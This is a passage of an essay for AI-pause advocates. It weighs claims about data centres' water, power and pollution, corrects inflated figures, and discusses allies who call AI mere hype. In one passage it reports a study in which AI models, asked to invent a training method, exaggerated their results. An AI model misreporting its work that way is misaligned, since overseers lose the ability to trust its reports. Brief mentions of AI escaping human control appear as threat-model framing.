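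In March 2025 a LessWrong user asked why so many people who care about AI safety do not endorse PauseAI. Thinking its arguments are poor is a respectable reason to stay away, and Leahy and Gabe's standard does not require anyone to join a march. But if someone who stays away for this reason wants a halt herself, the standard requires her to say so publicly and to say which of PauseAI's arguments she thinks are wrong. Otherwise officials will assume she thinks scaling can safely continue, and PauseAI will keep using those arguments.

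## Claims that AI drains water and ruins the environment

A pause advocate has to check her allies' arguments before she can tell them which are wrong, and the claim that AI drains water takes more checking than most. Much of the confusion comes from the word "use", which can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a data centre takes from the mains, a river or a well. Consumption is the part that doesn't return to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water on site, and the power stations that supply them consume a good deal more.

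### The national share

Most estimates begin with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025). The report estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres (17.4 billion US gallons) of water on site in 2023, about three times as much as in 2014. Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons) more, bringing the total to about 228 billion gallons.

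The United States consumed roughly 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day in the early 2010s, or about 48,000 billion gallons a year, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. On-site cooling at data centres accounted for about 0.04% of national consumption, and cooling and electricity together for about 0.5%. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also puts the combined share below 1%, using figures from the US Geological Survey. Neither think tank is hostile to the industry, but anyone can repeat the division, and the estimates of data centres' water use come from a government laboratory.

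An advocate who looked up data centres' water use in a reputable source could still overstate it in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts their direct share of US consumption at about 2%, a figure it takes from an association of water utilities. It also puts their direct use in 2023 at 17 billion gallons. Two per cent of national consumption would be more than 900 billion gallons, so the percentage must be wrong or refer to a much smaller total. Anyone who repeated it would overstate the share about fiftyfold.

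The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports that two Harvard researchers estimated that 472 large US data centres account for about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it used to generate electricity. That leaves about 75 billion litres (20 billion gallons) for cooling, close to the earlier estimate.

The total is growing quickly, though. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), the Berkeley laboratory's update, estimated that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%. If water use per unit of electricity stayed at the laboratory's earlier estimate, data centres would consume about 850 billion gallons in 2030, nine-tenths of it at power stations. That would be nearly 2% of national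 water consumption, though more wind and solar power would lower the figure.

### How 720 billion gallons came about

*The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, warns that by 2028 US data centres could use as many as 720 billion gallons of water a year "just to cool AI servers", enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. But Fortune (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency projects between 38 and 73 billion gallons that year for all data centres, including those that don't run AI.

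Food & Water Watch showed its calculation in an earlier fact sheet, *A No Brainer* (2025). It multiplied 300 terawatt-hours, the most electricity that AI servers seemed likely to need in 2028, by 2.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour. The second figure came from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, in which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote that data centres can evaporate roughly 1 to 9 litres (9 litres is 2.4 gallons) per kilowatt-hour. The paper illustrates this range with Google's annual average and a large commercial data centre during an Arizona summer. Food & Water Watch in effect assumed that every AI server in the country would use water at the highest rate in the range all year.

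The Berkeley researchers put the actual average at 0.36 litres in 2023 and expected 0.45 to 0.48 by 2028, so the campaigners' rate was about nineteen times too high. The campaigners didn't need to do the multiplication, because Li and colleagues give a figure for on-site consumption by all US data centres in 2028 on the first page of their paper. It is 150 to 280 billion litres (about 40 to 74 billion gallons).

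| | Billion gallons a year | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| On-site cooling, 2023 | 17 | 0.04% |
| Cooling and electricity, 2023 | 228 | 0.5% |
| On-site cooling, 2028, as Fortune reported it | 38–73 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Cooling of AI servers alone, 2028, according to Food & Water Watch | 720 | 1.5% |
| Cooling and electricity, 2030, at the laboratory's rates | about 850 | 1.8% |

The figure of 720 billion gallons would be nearly right for 2028 if it included the water used to generate the electricity. Smith and colleagues forecast 464 terawatt-hours for that year, which would require about 610 billion gallons for cooling and electricity together. But the campaigners said "just to cool", and they added in their fact sheet that generating the electricity has a water footprint of its own. If they had written "to cool and power all data centres", they could have defended a large number.

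None of this shows that anyone at Food & Water Watch lied. The words "as many as" and "up to" make the sentence a statement about a maximum, and people looking for the worst case can easily multiply two maximums without asking whether the result could happen. In Saul's terms, the claim looks more like a negligent falsehood, made by an organisation whose role calls for careful checking. The group made the claim in the fact sheet and repeated it in the press release *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* and the 2026 report.

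The claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water has a similar history. Food & Water Watch cites an estimate that GPT-4 uses as much as three half-litre bottles to write a 100-word email. Li and his co-authors had estimated that GPT-3, an older model, needed one such bottle for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length replies. Their US average was about 17 millilitres per reply, of which only 2 evaporated at the data centre. The estimates are for different models, so they don't strictly conflict, but a ninetyfold gap should make a campaigner hesitate before repeating the claim.

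### Complaints that hold up

National averages don't show whether data centres strain local water supplies. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that they do, based on demand on the hottest days of the year. A water utility has to build pipes and treatment works for the day of highest demand. A data centre's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A site that averages half a million gallons a day may therefore need three million in a heatwave, when the system is already stretched. Data centres also evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with about 12% for a utility's other customers.

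Han and colleagues estimate that data centres would need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day of new peak water capacity by 2030 if they became no more efficient than they were in 2024. New York City's average supply is about 1 billion gallons a day. With steady efficiency improvements, data centres would need between 227 and 604 million. The paper also expects them to account for 4 to 7% of all the water consumed from US public systems in 2030. Their share of all US water consumption is far smaller, because farms, which consume most of the country's water, rarely get it from a public system, whereas data centres nearly always do. Shaolei Ren co-wrote both this paper and the one from which Food & Water Watch took its 2.4 gallons, so campaigners who trust his work can find a sounder argument in this one.

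Newton County in Georgia shows how a true complaint can get mixed up with a false one. Food & Water Watch says residents there reported dry taps after Meta developed a data centre nearby, and cites a *New York Times* story headlined "Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door". Andy Masley, an effective altruist who has spent much of his time since 2025 disputing claims about data centres, objects that the story is about construction, though a reader in a hurry would wrongly conclude that cooling the servers had emptied the taps. Newton County does have reason to worry about its water. When another data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, which might have used up the county's whole surplus, a representative of the water authority told a reporter, "we just don't have the water."

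Residents have other reasons to be suspicious. Fortune reported that in the first week of May 2026, developers in Georgia and Arizona were caught taking public water without authorisation after residents noticed. Companies also measure their water use in different ways, as the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026) points out, and some publish only partial data. Supply contracts can stop a town from disclosing what it has agreed to. Campaigners who complain that companies hide their data therefore have a point, and several bills in Congress would require companies to publish it.

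Complaints about electricity bills also have some basis. When a utility builds power lines and plants for a data centre, it may spread part of the cost over all its customers. PolitiFact checked a claim by a candidate for governor of Florida that data centres drive up bills by 30 or 40%. Its reporters agreed that data centres are raising bills, and found projections close to his figure in states with many of them, but found no public data showing that they had caused rises that large so far. The advocate at the rally was therefore justified in expecting bills to rise, provided she didn't claim a rise of that size.

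The laboratory attributed 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the electricity data centres used in 2023. That electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, at 0.34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour compared with 0.35. The problem is data centres' growing demand. They may account for a third of the increase in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and Food & Water Watch cites a Reuters report that in 2025 owners postponed or cancelled 60% of scheduled fossil-fuel plant retirements on the country's largest grid.

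Air pollution is the most local of these complaints, and it is serious in Memphis. Elon Musk's company xAI ran 35 gas turbines there without permits, according to the same report, and peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site rose by nearly 80%. The neighbourhood already had high rates of asthma and cancer. Advocates who want to support people with a grievance against an AI company can point to real harms like these without inventing any.

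The water claim can also make these other problems worse. A company that wants to end complaints about its water use can install dry cooling, which evaporates no water but uses more electricity. For one set of planned data centres in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts power demand by 25 to 35% during summer peaks. If campaigners won dry cooling there, the data centres would still open, but they would put more strain on the grid in the hottest weeks and might raise the campaigners' own bills.

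### The error in *Empire of AI*

The best-known mistake about AI and water came from a journalist, not a campaigner. In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, a community of about 88,000 people near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, argued that the true ratio was about 0.22, which would make the book wrong by a factor of 4,500. After Hao sent him her source, he told her that the number she had read as litres had to be in cubic metres, each of which is a thousand litres. Another document showed that the local water system supplied about 54 million cubic metres a year and that Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of that, or 5.4 million, which almost exactly matched the number in Hao's source.

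A simpler check would have suggested that the figure was wrong. Five million litres a year among 88,000 people is about 0.16 litres each per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. With the right unit, it is about 160 litres, which is a normal amount.

Hao and a Chilean collaborator investigated and confirmed the mistake. Hao (2025) explained in her published correction that the government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. She took full responsibility, thanked Masley, showed her arithmetic and sent her publisher a new sentence. Google had told the government that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, and the residents had used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The corrected book says that the data centre could use more water than all the residents combined.

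That still leaves a gap between her ratio of 1.045 and Masley's 0.22. She used the most that Google would have been allowed to draw, because nobody has established how much to discount a proposed data centre's maximum, and because companies sometimes ask for more later. Amazon asked for 48% more at three sites in Spain. Her sentence is accurate, since it says "could", but many readers will mistake the maximum for a forecast, and the two can be far apart. According to a local newspaper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Meta registered its Louisiana data centre to consume 8.4 billion gallons a year, but says it will use 500 to 600 million.

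Hao corrected a second passage, in which she had written that AI worldwide could "consume" between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had given that range for withdrawal, and their estimate for consumption was about one-eleventh as large. She changed the verb to "use".

Undark (2025), republishing a story from WIRED, called the first mistake a substantial error in a blockbuster book. Hao's critic was blunt in public, and she replied with her documents. Her response is a good example of why admitting a mistake need not destroy a case. A data centre that might use as much water as a whole town is still a striking fact, and people in Cerrillos can now cite it without being told that the figure is a thousand times too high.

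### Masley's reasons not to nod along

Masley worries about advanced AI himself. Among other dangers, he thinks AI systems might develop their own goals and override ours. People often ask him why he doesn't let the misconceptions stand for the sake of safety. He answered them in a 2026 essay, warning that his views were speculative and that he was "not-super-confident" in them.

He began writing about the subject because he kept meeting people who refused to try a chatbot on environmental grounds, although a prompt used only about as much energy as ten Google searches. He thought their refusal was bad for safety, because watching how quickly AI improves is the easiest way to come to take it seriously. He also thinks the environmental claims reinforce the belief that AI is useless, since it is hard to believe that a prompt is both a shocking waste and a sign of great power.

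His political argument is that the data-centre backlash does little to slow dangerous AI. Most opponents object to the buildings and their local effects. In a poll he discusses, very few people who wrote out their reasons mentioned risks like those he worries about. If one county refuses a data centre, another usually wants it. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. He says the most capable models come from perhaps a dozen campuses, and that as far as he knew, no local campaign had blocked such a campus. He therefore expects bans to make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the companies keep training stronger models.

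He also fears that data centre bans will make better laws harder to pass. If one candidate wants to regulate AI models to prevent a catastrophe and another wants to ban data centres, he thinks voters will see the second as tougher on AI. Politicians who have backed a moratorium can claim to have dealt with the issue, so anyone who then proposes to regulate the models is asking them for a second AI bill. Hostility to large data centres might also push companies to scatter their computers or move them abroad, which would make dangerous training harder to detect and govern.

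The second half of the essay is about honesty, and its argument would apply even if the backlash did slow AI. Masley wants effective altruists working on AI safety to tell the public, in effect, "We will not be one of the groups abjectly bullshitting you". Safety advocates already ask people to believe something extreme. If they use the size of the danger to excuse false statistics, listeners will reasonably suspect that the advocates adopted the belief because it gives them excuses. Masley also expects bad statistics to attract people who don't like checking them, much as Rudolf had expected slogans to. And he doesn't want the public to mistake a concern he has had since 2016 for part of a general revulsion against chatbots. At one discussion, a panellist asked whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon", and Masley called this the most painful sentence he heard that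 year.

He explains why the rules of debate matter by imagining someone in the 1930s who realises that nuclear weapons are possible. If she wins people over with tricks, others with different fears have just as good a reason to use tricks, and the country splits into camps that can't change their minds when the facts become known. This is close to Alexander's point about symmetric weapons. The historical comparison is loose, because governments kept the bomb secret and most of the public debate began after they had used it. But the danger is realistic for AI, because well-informed people disagree about it so widely that most of them must be wrong about something important.

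Masley wrote that he knew of no AI safety group that promoted the false figures, that most people he knew in the field would patiently explain the problem if asked, and that nobody senior had ever told him to keep quiet. He is well placed to know, but this is one man's experience of a community he belongs to and likes, not a survey. It suggests that pause advocates are tempted mainly to stay silent about the false figures and share a platform with people who use them, and less often to repeat the figures themselves.

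### How well the reasons hold up

Masley is probably right about what people say their motives are, but their reasons may go deeper. Commenters on an earlier post of his pointed out that developers have asked farmers and officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that many residents feel rich outsiders are exploiting them. Someone who feels that way may cite water use because it sounds like a proper objection. Another commenter noticed that Masley had misread a poll. He had reported a 31-point swing towards data centres when people heard about water recycling, but the poll found that 37% said the information made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less so, which doesn't mean that 31% changed sides. Masley thanked the commenter and promised to edit the post.

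If the advocate at the rally says the water claim is wrong, most of the people who came out of distrust will stay. Those who came because of water may leave, but she would lose them anyway if data centers adopted a cooling system that used less water. How many people she loses depends on how many came for each reason.

Masley's claim that building moves elsewhere rests largely on his impressions. Food & Water Watch cites an estimate that local opposition had delayed or blocked $64 billion in projects by March 2025. The estimate doesn't show how many of those projects went ahead later or in another county, so it doesn't settle whether he is right.

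Masley quotes Narayanan's estimate without the working, so it needs careful handling. An average state has a fiftieth of the country's data centre construction. If AI progress followed construction alone, losing that fiftieth for a year would delay it by about a week. A delay of 5 to 10 hours therefore implies that progress depends fairly weakly on new buildings, or that most states have far less than an average share. Both are plausible, because better methods and chips also drive progress and data centres cluster in a few states. That clustering also makes the estimate a poor guide to a ban in Virginia or Texas, or in every state at once. The estimate does show that an advocate shouldn't expect one state's moratorium to give humanity much more time.

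His distinction between training and everyday use is weaker. Companies train models with money they earn from running them, and many of the same chips can do either job. The laboratory expected training to take only slightly more than half of AI servers' electricity by 2028. If companies can't build enough capacity to serve their customers, they must turn some away or take computers from training, and either would slow them down somewhat. He also acknowledges that Memphis is an exception to his rule about remote campuses, because xAI trains models there beside people who have good reason to object.

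The fear that moratoria displace other laws is the most worrying of his reasons and the one with the least evidence. He offers political commentary and a guess about voters' attention. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a Senate bill introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI, so a senator who backed it could hardly claim to have finished with the subject. The bill was still in committee at the end of July. His worry has more force for county zoning bans, which contain no such condition.

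Masley also goes further than the evidence on water. In *The AI water issue is fake* he argues that AI's water use isn't a problem nationally, locally or for individuals, and that data centres bring in so much tax that they can be among the best new buildings for a town short of water. He is right about the national picture, but his local claim doesn't fit Newton County, or a utility that would need decades to find another source. Tax revenue can't quickly increase a town's water supply. He believes that people who knew all the benefits and drawbacks would usually choose to let the data centres be built. He may be right, but that is his judgement about what they value, and a pause advocate can reject it while accepting every figure he gives.

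The strongest case against Masley rests on what local campaigns achieve beyond individual bans. They teach people to pack a council meeting and beat a very rich company. They also make politicians notice that opposing AI companies wins votes, which no essay on existential risk had done on the same scale. Food & Water Watch was, by its own account, probably the first national organisation to demand a national moratorium, and the Senate now has a bill. Masley grants that he could be badly wrong if the backlash ends in a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good governance. A pause advocate could answer that she is working towards that outcome, and that campaigners have to win some local moratoriums before they can get a national one.

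I think honesty may be rewarded less than Masley hopes. A sympathetic reader under his essay found it hard to argue that public debate rewards effective altruists for honesty, and another joked about refusing to listen to a mouthpiece for billionaires, which is what his real critics call him.

These objections give the advocate good reasons to value the backlash, and perhaps to spend less time than Masley does correcting it, but no reason to repeat the false figures. The movement's real grievances would remain if every campaigner dropped the 720 billion figure. Repeating it lets an opponent refute it with simple arithmetic and avoid talking about Memphis.

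### Backing a moratorium for one's own reasons

An advocate who wants to stop the construction of more powerful AI systems can support a national moratorium on data centres because she thinks it would help, and still reject half of what its best-known supporters say. The Senate bill makes this easy because its stated purpose is to protect the public from the dangers of AI. She can speak for it without mentioning water.

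She should read any joint letter carefully before signing it. If it opens with the 720 billion gallon figure, she would be asserting that figure along with everyone else who signs, and should ask the organisers to remove it or write her own letter. She might offer them the figures on peak demand instead, which are alarming enough in a town with little water to spare.

Where she speaks matters too. A senator deciding on a national moratorium weighs many considerations and may not care much about one bad number, while a county board deciding on a single site may be voting on little besides the water supply. If the advocate sits at that hearing, knows that a false claim is about to settle the vote, and says nothing because she likes the result, she lets the board decide on grounds she knows are wrong. Her private worry about extinction doesn't change that, since the board isn't considering it.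 She could say that the site's yearly water use looks manageable, ask about its peak demand, and then explain why she opposes the site anyway.

She also needs to know what would end the moratorium. Food & Water Watch wants it to last until there are rules to protect people and the environment, and rules for AI that cover jobs, copyright, privacy, children, deepfakes and democracy, among other issues. Loss of human control is not on the list. The group opened its 2025 fact sheet by contrasting the existential threat in science fiction with the threat it said AI poses "in reality" to climate goals. Construction could resume once Congress had met every demand on the list, which is the same problem as with Miller's "stable target". She would do better to raise this while her allies are still drafting their demands, which she can only do if they know why she is there.

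## Allies who say AI is only hype

A pause advocate can think an ally is wrong about AI's water use and still agree with him that AI is a serious matter. Marching beside someone who says AI is only hype is more awkward, because her case depends on these systems becoming powerful enough to escape human control. If she speaks right after someone who calls the machines in the proposed data centre "glorified autocomplete", the crowd has just heard that her fears are unfounded.

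People use the word "hype" for at least four claims, and often slide from one to another without noticing:

- The models do not work. They string words together without understanding and cannot do what the companies promise.
- Progress has stalled. The models have their uses but will not get much better.
- The industry is a financial bubble. Investors have put in far more than they will ever get back.
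- Warnings of extinction are marketing. Companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

### Which claims undercut a pause

The existential-risk case for a pause rests on three claims: AI could become powerful enough to take control away from people, nobody knows how to prevent this reliably, and halting development would help. A listener persuaded that AI can never become powerful rejects the first claim, and the other two depend on it. She therefore has little reason to support limits on powerful AI.

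An ally who says AI is only hype may still want limits on AI companies, because they use artists' work without paying or push up her electricity bill. But some of her complaints could become arguments for faster development. If she objects that a hospital's chatbot gives patients bad advice, the company can offer to build a better one.

An EA Forum commenter took this argument further. If AI posed no risk of extinction, the commenter argued, showing that the companies do some harm would not show that people should oppose them overall, just as wind farms may be worth building even though they harm some wildlife. The other person in the exchange had pointed out that, in practice, people who work on AI ethics oppose AI development more than people who work on AI safety. Both can be right, because what a belief logically implies is a poor guide to who will attend a rally.

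Weak AI can also do real damage. One commenter on *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026), a post on the blog Pharyngula, mocked people who say of AI systems that "they are no good yet they steal our jobs". Another correctly replied that an employer may happily replace a competent person with a mediocre chatbot that costs less and never argues. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, thinks one of the biggest dangers is that people will trust brittle systems with decisions those systems can't handle. These are good reasons to restrict where companies use AI, but much weaker reasons to stop them from training a stronger model.

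The claim that progress has stalled does less harm to the case for a pause. It removes the urgency, but someone who believes it might still want rules in place because a new method could restart progress. They should also think companies would lose little from a pause, since they would only be giving up improvements they were not going to make. The claims about a bubble and about marketing are compatible with a pause, provided nobody treats them as proof that the technology is weak.

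### "Stochastic Parrots" and its heirs

The sceptics' favourite slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who wanted AI developers to slow down. They asked of language models, "How big is too big?" They urged researchers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, to document their training data instead of taking in the whole web, and to look for directions other than ever larger models. They acknowledged that the bigger models did better on a wide range of tests.

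According to the parrot passage, a language model's text rests on no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) read the passage sympathetically, line by line. He had the most trouble with the claim about the reader's mind, because companies tune their models' answers to suit an imagined reader. He defended the claim about intention by remarking that a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic. Even if he is right about intention, a program that means nothing by its output might still find a hole in a hospital's security, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting to win. Many people who repeat the parrot slogan nonetheless take it as a claim about what models can do.

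In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose authors objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of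 us don't have."

Four people who had warned against ever larger models declined to support a campaign to stop making them larger, because they thought its reasons were false. Pause advocates may regret that decision, but it was a good example of disclosure. The four said which demands they shared and which claims they rejected, and they made it clear that they did not believe superhuman AI was coming.

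The linguist Emily Bender still holds much the same view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a grant proposal, and she says it was a marketing term even then. She is right that the term covers chess programs, protein-folding systems and chatbots, but its vagueness doesn't show that those systems are weak. Anyone drafting a law to pause AI will still have to say which of them the law covers.

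On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time. That day Bender told KIRO 7, a local television station, that regulators should attend to "the real harms" to the environment, workers, education and healthcare (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She feared that the new money would help steer officials towards hypothetical dangers. Two weeks earlier, in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Timnit Gebru had said she was exasperated at having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist".

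The Pharyngula post is closer to what an advocate will hear at a rally. Its author says AI is not "intelligent at all" and describes people who cite Yudkowsky as victims of "extreme derangement". He would also vote to stop a local data centre, "no question", but a pause advocate could expect very little other support from him.

### What models could do by late 2026

The claims that the models do not work and that progress has stalled are false. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman accuses his fellow progressives of denying AI as the right once denied climate change. His evidence includes AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of virologists on laboratory protocols in their own field.

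He also cites METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours earlier in 2026. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (2026). An AI that could only repeat what people had written could not have produced this proof, because nobody had written one.

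The sceptics are still right that AI is unreliable. METR's figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time. Bregman himself mentions that Klarna replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then quietly rehired people, and that McDonald's abandoned a drive-thru system that kept putting bacon on ice cream.

Bregman overstates his case in places. He says AI is "improving itself now" because it writes more than 90% of the code inside leading companies. But Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and both exaggerated their results ("Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", October 2026). An advocate who tells an ally that he underrates AI should not also repeat Bregman's claim.

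### Whether the industry is a bubble

Bregman presents talk of a bubble as what deniers fall back on once "it's just a parrot" stops working. He doesn't show that the same people made both claims, and someone could be impressed by the models from the start and still think investors were paying too much. In a bubble, prices are higher than future profits will justify. Bregman himself points out that railways changed the world in the nineteenth century and ruined many of their investors.

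The evidence on whether AI is only hype is mixed. Against the claim, Bregman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. He also disputes the 95% failure rate for corporate AI projects that a widely shared study supposedly found. The 95% included the 80% of companies that had never tried one. Out of every hundred companies, twenty tried and five succeeded, a success rate of one in four.

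Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (October 2026). By late October the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (2026). Revenue would have to keep growing very fast for years to repay that spending. An ally who expects a crash may be right, and a pause advocate has no reason to correct him unless he also claims that a crash would prove the models useless.

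A LessWrong commenter had come across a more cynical idea, that people should disbelieve in AI's abilities because this would make the bubble burst sooner. This seems unlikely to work, because investors look at sales, which come from customers who have already tried the product. If it did work, companies would have less money for training, which a pause advocate might welcome, but the existing chips and models would survive. Voters would also have come to believe that there was nothing to regulate, just when a weakened industry was least able to resist regulation. Advocates would do well to say before any crash that a fall in share prices would not make AI safe.

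### Warnings as marketing

Gebru told Duran that the billionaires' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. That would help explain why a company would advertise a product by saying it might kill everyone, which at first seems odd. Gebru thinks OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up this talk because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares.

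Warnings like these can help a company, and the public has good reason to discount them when they come from someone with shares to sell. But Gebru's own story suggests that the fear came before the share sales. She recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every single human. She also said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Different companies may have different motives, but a theory that explains both selling and not selling is hard to test. It also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky gives such warnings, since he wants the companies to stop.

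A motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Bregman, the British government's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, also found that Mythos could discover and exploit critical vulnerabilities. A sceptic who reasonably suspects a publicity stunt can check such a claim against independent tests like this one, without guessing at anyone's sincerity. The institute's finding confirms one warning about hacking but leaves open whether AI could cause extinction.

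Salvaggio thinks the evidence for superhuman AI is flimsy, but he rejects the idea that the people he meets at AI risk conferences are cynics or frauds. He describes them as well-meaning experts with a faith he doesn't share. An ally who distrusts the companies' warnings can see the campaigners the same way and still support a pause. If an executive is exaggerating the danger for money, that is another reason not to leave him in charge.

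### Capability denial

Rationalists call the belief that AI can't do much "capabilities denial". *Capabilities denial*, a LessWrong post that GPT-4 mostly wrote from a user's prompt, defined the term as claiming that AI systems are much less powerful than they are. It observed that people who claim this are often hostile to AI too, because they think its weaknesses make it dangerous.

A longer LessWrong post later argued that dislike of AI could lead more people to deny its capabilities. People who hate AI want it to be bad in every way, so they decide that it is also useless, and then warnings of extinction sound absurd to them. Masley similarly thinks that claims about AI's water use reinforce the belief that AI is a waste. As evidence, the LessWrong writer described Reddit users who dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated, but called this evidence weak and had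 found no polling on the question. The writer proposed talking more about what AI can do and less about extinction.

One commenter, a PauseAI volunteer who talks to students and strangers on the street, said the most common objection was that AI won't be very powerful, ahead of the objection that nothing can be done. The volunteer had also noticed people becoming more willing to discuss extinction over that year. Another commenter expected almost everyone to change their minds as the models improved, and thought they would probably forget they had ever called AI stupid. A third asked whether the mocking slogans could change so that they were still derisive but didn't imply that AI is weak.

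These are impressions from a self-selected group, but the volunteer's experience is a warning to a campaign that is tempted to leave "it's just autocomplete" unchallenged. If disbelief in AI's power is the main reason people don't support a pause, allies who spread that disbelief lose the campaign potential supporters, even if they help to block data centres.

Persuading people of AI's power may not win them over, though. One commenter gave sceptical friends a coding agent and found that, once convinced, a disturbing number failed to think through the consequences. The commenter suspected that many safety researchers had likewise sped up AI because people who truly believe in the technology want to build it. Bregman accepts AI's power but rejects a moratorium. Like Masley, he expects it would move construction elsewhere, and he wants Europe to build data centres faster.

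### Working with people who think powerful AI is far off

Some people on the EA Forum would rather work with the doubters than convert them. One commenter wanted more alliances with people who don't expect superhuman AI soon, and said that those who complain of "insane hype" were not all blind. The commenter had come to feel that arguing with them about how good chatbots are was like doing marketing for the companies. The commenter suggested rules that apply only when a model passes a stated danger threshold, since people who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the threshold.

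People who disagree about AI timelines can also agree about corporate power. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another EA Forum post, blames a handful of companies for developing dangerous AI and points to past limits on corporate power, such as American trust-busting in the early twentieth century. A sceptic could accept nearly all of that. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said of people worried about everyday harms, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet." Someone who complains about her bills may never have formed a view on whether AI can become powerful, so an advocate shouldn't mistake her for a committed sceptic.

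Anton Leicht, a commentator, fears in the same article that a popular movement would drop extinction from its demands and squander the credibility of AI safety experts. His fear is most plausible when the allies believe that extinction is a fairy tale. Some demands would survive that disagreement, because each side can want them for its own reasons:

| Demand | A pause advocate's reason | A sceptic's reason |
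|---|---|---|
| Watermarks on synthetic media | Capable AI could deceive people on a large scale | Fraud and fake pictures are already a problem |
| Independent tests before release | They may reveal dangerous abilities | They may reveal that the product doesn't work |
| A halt to new data centres | It might slow training | It spares residents the noise and the bills |
| A stop once a model passes a danger line | She expects models to pass it | It costs nothing if none ever does |
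| A treaty against superhuman AI | It is her main demand | None, since such AI will never exist |

The danger line is the most useful of these to an advocate, because it would limit powerful AI and a sceptic could support it without changing her mind, though she might still refuse. Bender and her colleagues objected to the 2023 letter partly because it treated "powerful digital minds" as a serious prospect, and a law that names a danger line does much the same.

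Salvaggio describes how such compromises disadvantage sceptics. People who expect superhuman AI developed much of the shared vocabulary of "safety" and "responsibility". In the meetings he attends, asking whether AI might control society is acceptable, but asking whether AI companies might is considered "political". Other attendees apologise before voicing a doubt. If pause advocates want sceptics to tolerate talk of extinction, they should be willing to let sceptics say on their platforms that the danger is imaginary, and to respond to that claim.

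### When a new model arrives

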